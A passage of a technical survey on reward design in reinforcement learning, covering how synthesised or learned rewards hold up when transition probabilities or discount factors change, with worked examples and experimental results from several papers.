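Keeping the change to the reward as small as possible becomes much harder when several policies are acceptable. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) assumes that T is known and requires every nearly optimal policy to take only allowed actions in the states it reaches. It proves that even finding a change whose cost is reasonably close to the minimum is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from minimising the cost, because a large enough allowed-action reward would satisfy the requirement.

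The problem is easy if actions never affect the next state, because the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, only the second is permitted, and its reward must exceed the others by at least 0.1. Banihashem and colleagues' formula lowers the first reward to 0.85 and raises the second to 0.95.

### Rewards for lower discount factors

Sowerby and colleagues wanted rewards that agents learn from quickly, and their method also produces rewards that tolerate a lower discount factor γ. Their linear program requires the target action in every state to have a higher value than the others at both the environment's γ and a lower one. They call the lowest γ at which the target policy is still optimal the reward's "subjective discount".

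Their definition requires the policy to be optimal at every discount factor between the subjective discount and γ, but the program checks only the two ends. A reward can work at both ends and fail in between, as in the example with routes X and Y. A designer can cover the values in between by using the constraint-adding loop to search for the worst γ instead of the worst T. That search is much easier because γ is a single number.

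In the 60-state corridor with γ = 0.95, they required the best action to win by at least 0.01:

| Reward in the corridor | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| −1 per step | 0.925 |
| −1 per step and +1 at the goal | 0.924 |
| Rewards at 19 subgoals, rising towards the goal | 0.823 |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.213 |

With a penalty of 1 per step, moving right from the far end of the corridor is better than moving left by γ⁵⁹, because the benefit comes only when the agent reaches the goal. This advantage falls to 0.01 at γ = 0.925. Rewards along the way bring the benefit within a few steps, but they fit one corridor, and Sowerby and colleagues did not test them with different transitions.

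They also tried a small grid with a goal and a lava square, where the usual rewards are −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for lava. Of about ten million random reward functions, 5,000 made the target policy optimal, and the lowest subjective discount among these was about 0.55. The linear program reduced it almost to zero with rewards of −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava. With these rewards, an agent's preferred action matched the target policy at 88,364 of 100,000 steps on average, compared with 83,666 for the usual rewards. In another test, agents learned best from rewards with an intermediate subjective discount, so making a reward as tolerant as possible can slow learning.

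*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) presents a scheme that changes the reward during learning. Each update gives the lowest allowed reward to the worst action the agent still takes and to those it has already dropped, and gives the highest to all others. An agent that follows immediate rewards therefore drops one bad action per update. Once only the target action is left, the reward is an allowed-action reward on a different scale.

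### Repairing a reward after a known change

If the designer knows exactly how the environment has changed, a formula can adjust the old reward. Let Q\* and V\* be the optimal values under the old reward, transition probabilities T and discount factor γ. For new values T' and γ', set

R'(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ' Σ_{s'} T'(s' | s, a) V\*(s')

The optimal action values Q in the new environment must satisfy the Bellman equation

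Q(s, a) = R'(s, a) + γ' Σ_{s'} T'(s' | s, a) max_{a'} Q(s', a')

If Q = Q\*, the maximum on the right is V\*(s'), so the two sums cancel and leave Q\*(s, a) on both sides. Q\* is the only solution when γ' is below 1, so the old optimal action values are also optimal in the new environment. Every state keeps the same best actions, including ties.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a closely related theorem for agents penalized for departing from a default policy. Their formula corrects for changed transition probabilities when γ stays the same. They leave changes in γ and agents without the penalty to future work. The derivation above covers changes in γ for agents without the penalty.

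In the near/far example, suppose γ drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The value of choosing far then falls from 0.72 to 0.48 at A and from 0.36 to 0.24 at B. The formula adds 0.24 to the reward for choosing far at A and 0.12 at B, which restores the old values. Because the repaired reward can depend on where the robot makes its choice, the formula also works in the third warehouse, even though no single outcome reward works for both that warehouse and the first.

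The formula does not preserve every policy ordering. In the environment with a left and a right state, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 put π₁₂ above π₂₁, and repairing the reward with the formula does not undo this. The formula preserves how much return the agent loses by taking each inferior action in each state, but the reversal came from a change in how often the agent visits the two states. To restore the original ordering, the designer would have to run the linear program again.

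Potential shaping shows what the repair really does. Shaping R' with the potential V\* under T' and γ' gives

Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This reward is 0 for each action that was optimal in the old environment and negative for every other action. It contains neither T' nor γ', and it ranks policies the same way as R' in the new environment. A designer who only wants to preserve the old optimal actions could therefore use it from the start and never need to repair it.

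The same algebra shows that an error in T acts like an error in the reward. For example, lowering p at A from 0.9 to 0.85 affects the robot's choice in the same way as subtracting 0.09 from the reward for choosing far at A. The margin c in the leader–follower game covers only changes to the rewards that the leader adds, so it does not protect against errors in T in general. Wu and colleagues also define a wider margin over the rewards for all states and actions, which absorbs small errors in T if the target policy reaches every state.

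### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the designer must know | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust synthesis | A set that contains the true T | A smaller margin, possibly no solution, and a hard search |
| Separate worst cases | A separate range for each row of T | More margin than necessary, and some good rewards |
| Leader–follower margin | T and γ exactly, and the agent's reward approximately | More of the reward budget |
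| Penalties with a margin | The target policy and a set of plausible environments | Large penalties in rarely visited states |
| Two discount factors | T exactly, and the lowest likely γ | A smaller action gap |
| Repair | The old and new T and γ exactly | The ranking of inferior policies, and any fixed limit on rewards |

The choice also depends on whether the designer wants to preserve the agent's actions or the reasons for them. If p at A falls to 0.1, repair adds 1.44 to the reward for choosing far there, and the robot keeps travelling to a shelf that is empty nine times out of ten. Penalties large enough to cover that value of p also keep the robot travelling there. Robust synthesis with rewards on outcomes finds no solution if U includes p = 0.1 at A and p = 0.7 at B, so the designer learns that the list of acceptable policies may need to change.

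## Experiments with changed environments and with human designers

Proofs and worked examples can show that a reward may fail when its environment changes, but not how often. Experiments on randomly generated environments give a better idea of the frequency. The experiments closest to testing a synthesised reward in a new environment use rewards learned from behaviour, and the differences between learned and synthesised rewards affect how far the results apply to synthesised ones.

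### How often a suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues measured how often a random task has a suitable reward at all. For each setting, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at random and ran their linear program on each, for both the exact-tie and the range version of the task. The default environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and the default task had two acceptable policies. They then varied one feature at a time:

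- the number of states
- the number of actions
- the discount factor
- the number of acceptable policies
- how much the acceptable policies differ from each other
- the entropy of the transitions, which is zero when every action has a certain outcome and highest when all next states are equally likely

The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and it fell sharply as those policies differed more. Many tasks had a suitable reward only in the range version. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they sampled, and they draw no conclusion from their results on the discount factor γ and entropy.

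For exact ties, γ should make no difference to the default task. The earlier argument about allowed-action rewards implies that if the agent reaches every state under every policy, a reward exists only for tasks that can be written as a list of permitted actions for each state. Two policies form such a list only if they differ in a single state. Four states and three actions give 81 policies, and each differs in one state from 8 of the other 80. A reward therefore exists for 10% of pairs, whatever T and γ are. An estimate from 200 random pairs could differ from this by about four percentage points either way through chance alone.

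Transition entropy affects these pairs only when some transitions become impossible. If an acceptable policy never reaches some state, changing its action there gives two more policies with the same value, but the task allows only two policies in total. The share can then only fall below 10%.

The survey solves for a new reward in every setting, so it cannot show whether an old reward still satisfies the constraints after T or γ changes. It would count the near/far task as expressible at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, although the reward the program returns at 0.9 fails at 0.6. To test an old reward, an experimenter would have to keep it fixed, recompute the occupancies under the new T or γ, and check the constraints again.

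### A synthesised reward with a learning agent

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues trained an agent on a synthesised reward in a standard four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall. The agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The task had two acceptable policies, both very cautious. Under either policy, an agent next to the fire heads in a safe direction that makes no progress and relies on a slip to move it along.

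The agent trained for 250 episodes of ten steps each using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. Over 50 repetitions, agents with the synthesised reward quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. Agents with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire fell slightly short of a perfect match, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal.

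Abel and colleagues used the same slip probability for synthesis and for training, so they did not test how much it could change before the reward stopped making the task's policies optimal. An agent that never slipped would make no progress from the cells next to the fire under either policy. A reward that kept those policies optimal in a grid without slipping would therefore pass a robustness test but produce useless behaviour in those cells.

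### Experts with different discount factors

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, tested learned rewards under new transition probabilities and discount factors. They assume that several experts share one reward but plan with different discount factors. The learner is given each expert's policy and the transition probabilities T, and must infer the reward and the discount factors together.

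In the smallest example, the agent can go straight for a final state worth 10, which it reaches with probability 0.95 per attempt. It can also stop on the way at a state worth 6, which it reaches with probability 0.9 per attempt, or at one worth 7, which it reaches with probability 0.6. The direct route is best when the discount factor γ is below about 0.43, the stop worth 6 is best between 0.43 and 0.88, and the stop worth 7 is best above 0.88. The learner sees one expert from each range.

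Yao and colleagues first extended Ng and Russell's linear program by summing the gaps between the best and second-best actions over all experts. This program assigned the experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, and rewarded only the final state. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return and every route eventually reaches the final state, so all routes tie. The second and third experts' choices count as optimal only because of that tie, and any lower γ breaks it in favour of the direct route. At γ = 0.95, for example, an agent with this reward would go straight to the final state, for a return of 9.97 under the true reward, whereas stopping at the state worth 7 would give 15.97.

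Their improved program maximises the smallest gap instead of the total, counting only states where the experts' policies can be told apart. This is close to maximising the margin ε in synthesis. They also developed a method for experts who choose partly at random.

The learned rewards were tested on 100 random combinations of transition probabilities and γ for each of three environments. For each combination, the loss was measured as the value that the best policy under the learned reward lost under the true reward, as a fraction of the best achievable value. The second environment is a grid with a small reward in one corner and a large one in another. The third is a grid with a cliff, where the agent has to weigh the risk of falling against a large reward.

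| Method | Small example | Two rewards | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap | 0.213 | – | – |
| Smallest gap | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.0 |
| Partly random experts | 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.0 |

In the small example, maximising the smallest gap reduced the average loss from 21% to about 1%. The results for the two-reward grid are harder to interpret. The average loss there was 0.039, with a standard deviation of 0.117, so some losses were much larger than the average. Each step also carries a penalty of 2, so the best achievable value can be negative at a low γ. Dividing a loss by a negative value would give a negative score, which could cancel losses elsewhere.

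A wrong discount factor did not always do harm. In the small example, the program that maximises the smallest gap estimated the three discount factors as roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. The second estimate is too low, because that expert's choice is optimal under the true reward only when the discount factor is above 0.43, but the learned reward still transferred well. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which concern the worst reward that fits the behaviour, not the one a particular program selects.

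Fixing the discount factors in advance was riskier. Yao and colleagues took two experts in the small example and tried every pair of different discount factors on a grid from 0 to 1. For each pair, exactly one reward (up to a constant) explained both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards lost, on average, more than half the achievable value in the new environments, even though they fit the original behaviour perfectly. The 40% figure does not measure the harm from a small error in γ, because most pairs on the grid are far from the true values.

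In each of the three environments, only the true discount factors fitted when there were three experts. The extra expert ruled out wrong discount factors, much as an extra environment rules out rewards in the pooled linear program.

These tests measure success by the true reward, which can make a different policy optimal in each new environment, whereas a synthesised reward has to satisfy the same constraints as before. An average loss of 1% could also occur alongside many failed constraints, since an agent loses very little value by picking the worse of two nearly equal actions. Yao and colleagues changed T and γ together, so their averages do not show which change caused more of the loss.

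### Learning from several environments

Kleine Buening and colleagues varied only the transitions, in random environments with 50 states, four actions and rewards that depended only on the state. In each of ten rounds, three learners each watched an expert complete one run. The first learner chose the most informative environment each time, using the algorithm described earlier, the second drew environments at random, and the third always used the original environment. The researchers then scored each learner's reward in 500 test environments where the expert had never acted, and averaged the results over five random problems.

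The learner that chose its environments lost the least value throughout the ten rounds. All three learners did worse as the test environments differed more from the original. In the environments available for demonstrations, a row of transition probabilities could change by up to 0.5 in L1 distance, 500 times the limit that the general perturbation bound set for the near/far reward.

The learner that chose its environments owed part of its advantage to learning more about the true reward rather than to tolerating change better. Even in the original environment, it did slightly better than the learner whose demonstrations all came from that environment. A designer who synthesises a reward has no hidden reward to discover, so would not get this part of the advantage.

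Random changes to the layout were not enough for the learner to find every goal in the maze with three goals. When the researchers blocked each square with probability 0.3, the expert either kept walking to the same goal or had no route to any goal. In a second maze, the learner still had not found all three goals after eight random layouts.

Larger tests used a continuous maze and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control simple robots. The robot tests varied gravity and the dimensions of the body. The learners that used several environments chose them from a list of 20, and ten different environments served as the test. Every learner received 50 expert runs in total. The table gives the average test score of new agents trained on each learned reward, where 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

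| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | Original only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Observing the expert in carefully chosen environments gave higher scores on all four tasks than observing it only in the original environment. The comparison with random environments is less clear, because every difference is less than twice its standard error. Most agents also scored well below the expert. On a fifth task, which uses a four-legged robot called Ant, agents trained on rewards learned from chosen and random environments scored −86 and −95, worse than agents that acted at random.

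On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions worked better than learning a reward. An agent trained to imitate the expert scored 130 in the test environments, but a similar agent scored only 22 in the continuous maze. Changes in gravity and body shape apparently left the right actions for swimming much the same, while new walls in the maze changed which actions were right. An allowed-action reward also preserves the original actions, so it would presumably do well on Swimmer and badly in the maze too.

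### Changed gravity

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, studied why rewards learned through adversarial imitation learning fail to transfer. In this method, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns rewards for fooling it. They identified two problems with using the classifier as a reward elsewhere.

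The classifier may learn to predict the next state and build potential shaping into its rewards, which ties the rewards to the original transitions. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues process the state and action separately and penalise any information about the next state in the result.

The classifier also gets worse at classifying bad behaviour, because by the end of training its examples come only from a skilled agent. A new agent trained from scratch may then receive high rewards for poor behaviour. Averaging the classifiers saved at different stages of training reduces this problem.

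The method was tested on four MuJoCo robots. New agents trained on a reward learned under normal gravity, but with gravity that varied between runs, from 5.3 to 18 m/s² (Earth's is about 9.8). Each time an agent's policy changed, the evaluation checked whether the learned and true rewards agreed on which policy was better, the old or the new. The rate of agreement is similar to the share of constraints that a reward satisfies in a policy ordering, but it covers only policies that the agent passes through during training.

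The two rewards agreed on 91% to 94% of these comparisons, depending on the robot. For five versions of earlier methods, agreement ranged from 24% to 87%. One of the five makes the reward depend only on the state, which should help prevent shaping, but its agreement was only 29% to 61%. This may be because the restriction does not address the classifier's forgetting.

In HalfCheetah, Luo and colleagues removed the penalty on next-state information. The resulting reward could still train an agent under normal gravity, but an agent trained on it under varied gravity learned nothing. Testing only in the original environment would not have revealed the problem. Too large a penalty also hurt performance, because it removed information that the reward needed.

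### Rewards written by hand

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines ten papers on driving and includes correspondence with their authors, who described how they had designed the reward for eight of the papers. In all eight cases, they started with a weighted sum of features and changed the weights or features by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. Anyone who reuses a reward without the other details may change the task by accident. For example, if a system makes a decision every 0.1 seconds with γ = 0.99, an event ten seconds away has a weight of about 0.37. With steps of 0.05 seconds and the same γ, the weight falls to about 0.13.

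In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how trial and error affects the rewards designers choose. A reward that matches the real goal exactly, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, is often hard to learn from, so designers replace it with one that gives more frequent feedback. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that such rewards can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so a reward that works well with one combination may work poorly with another. They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found evidence of the same overfitting.

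The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state and assigned rewards accordingly. Booth and colleagues point out that this can specify the wrong task, because the agent maximises the total reward over time. For example, suppose a robot can hand over a finished table for a reward of 1, which ends the run, or keep sanding it for 0.2 per step. At γ = 0.9, sanding forever earns a discounted total of 2, so the robot never hands over the table, even though doing so gives a higher immediate reward.

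At γ = 0.7, sanding forever is worth only about 0.67, and the robot hands over the table immediately. The reward fails at every γ above 0.8, but a designer who tested it only at 0.7 would see nothing wrong. Solving a linear program would give the margin, which trial and error does not reveal.

Testing in more than one environment can expose such mistakes. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program searches for unusual environments in which the designer's current reward might fail, so that the designer can revise it. In the evaluation, 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare with, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. Like the constraints in synthesis, these criteria check the agent's behaviour directly and do not require anyone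 to know the right reward.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes another option, a measure of how well a reward's ranking of trajectory distributions matches a person's ranking. A designer could compute it at several discount factors to see where the two rankings diverge. According to the paper, the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they want.

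Language models can now do some of the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several such methods, including RF-Agent, which uses a tree search to design reward functions, and REvolve, which evolves them with human feedback. A search that scores every candidate in one environment with one learning algorithm could overfit for the same reason that human designers do, and trying more candidates would increase the risk. Testing the final reward under transition probabilities and discount factors that the search never used would help detect overfitting.
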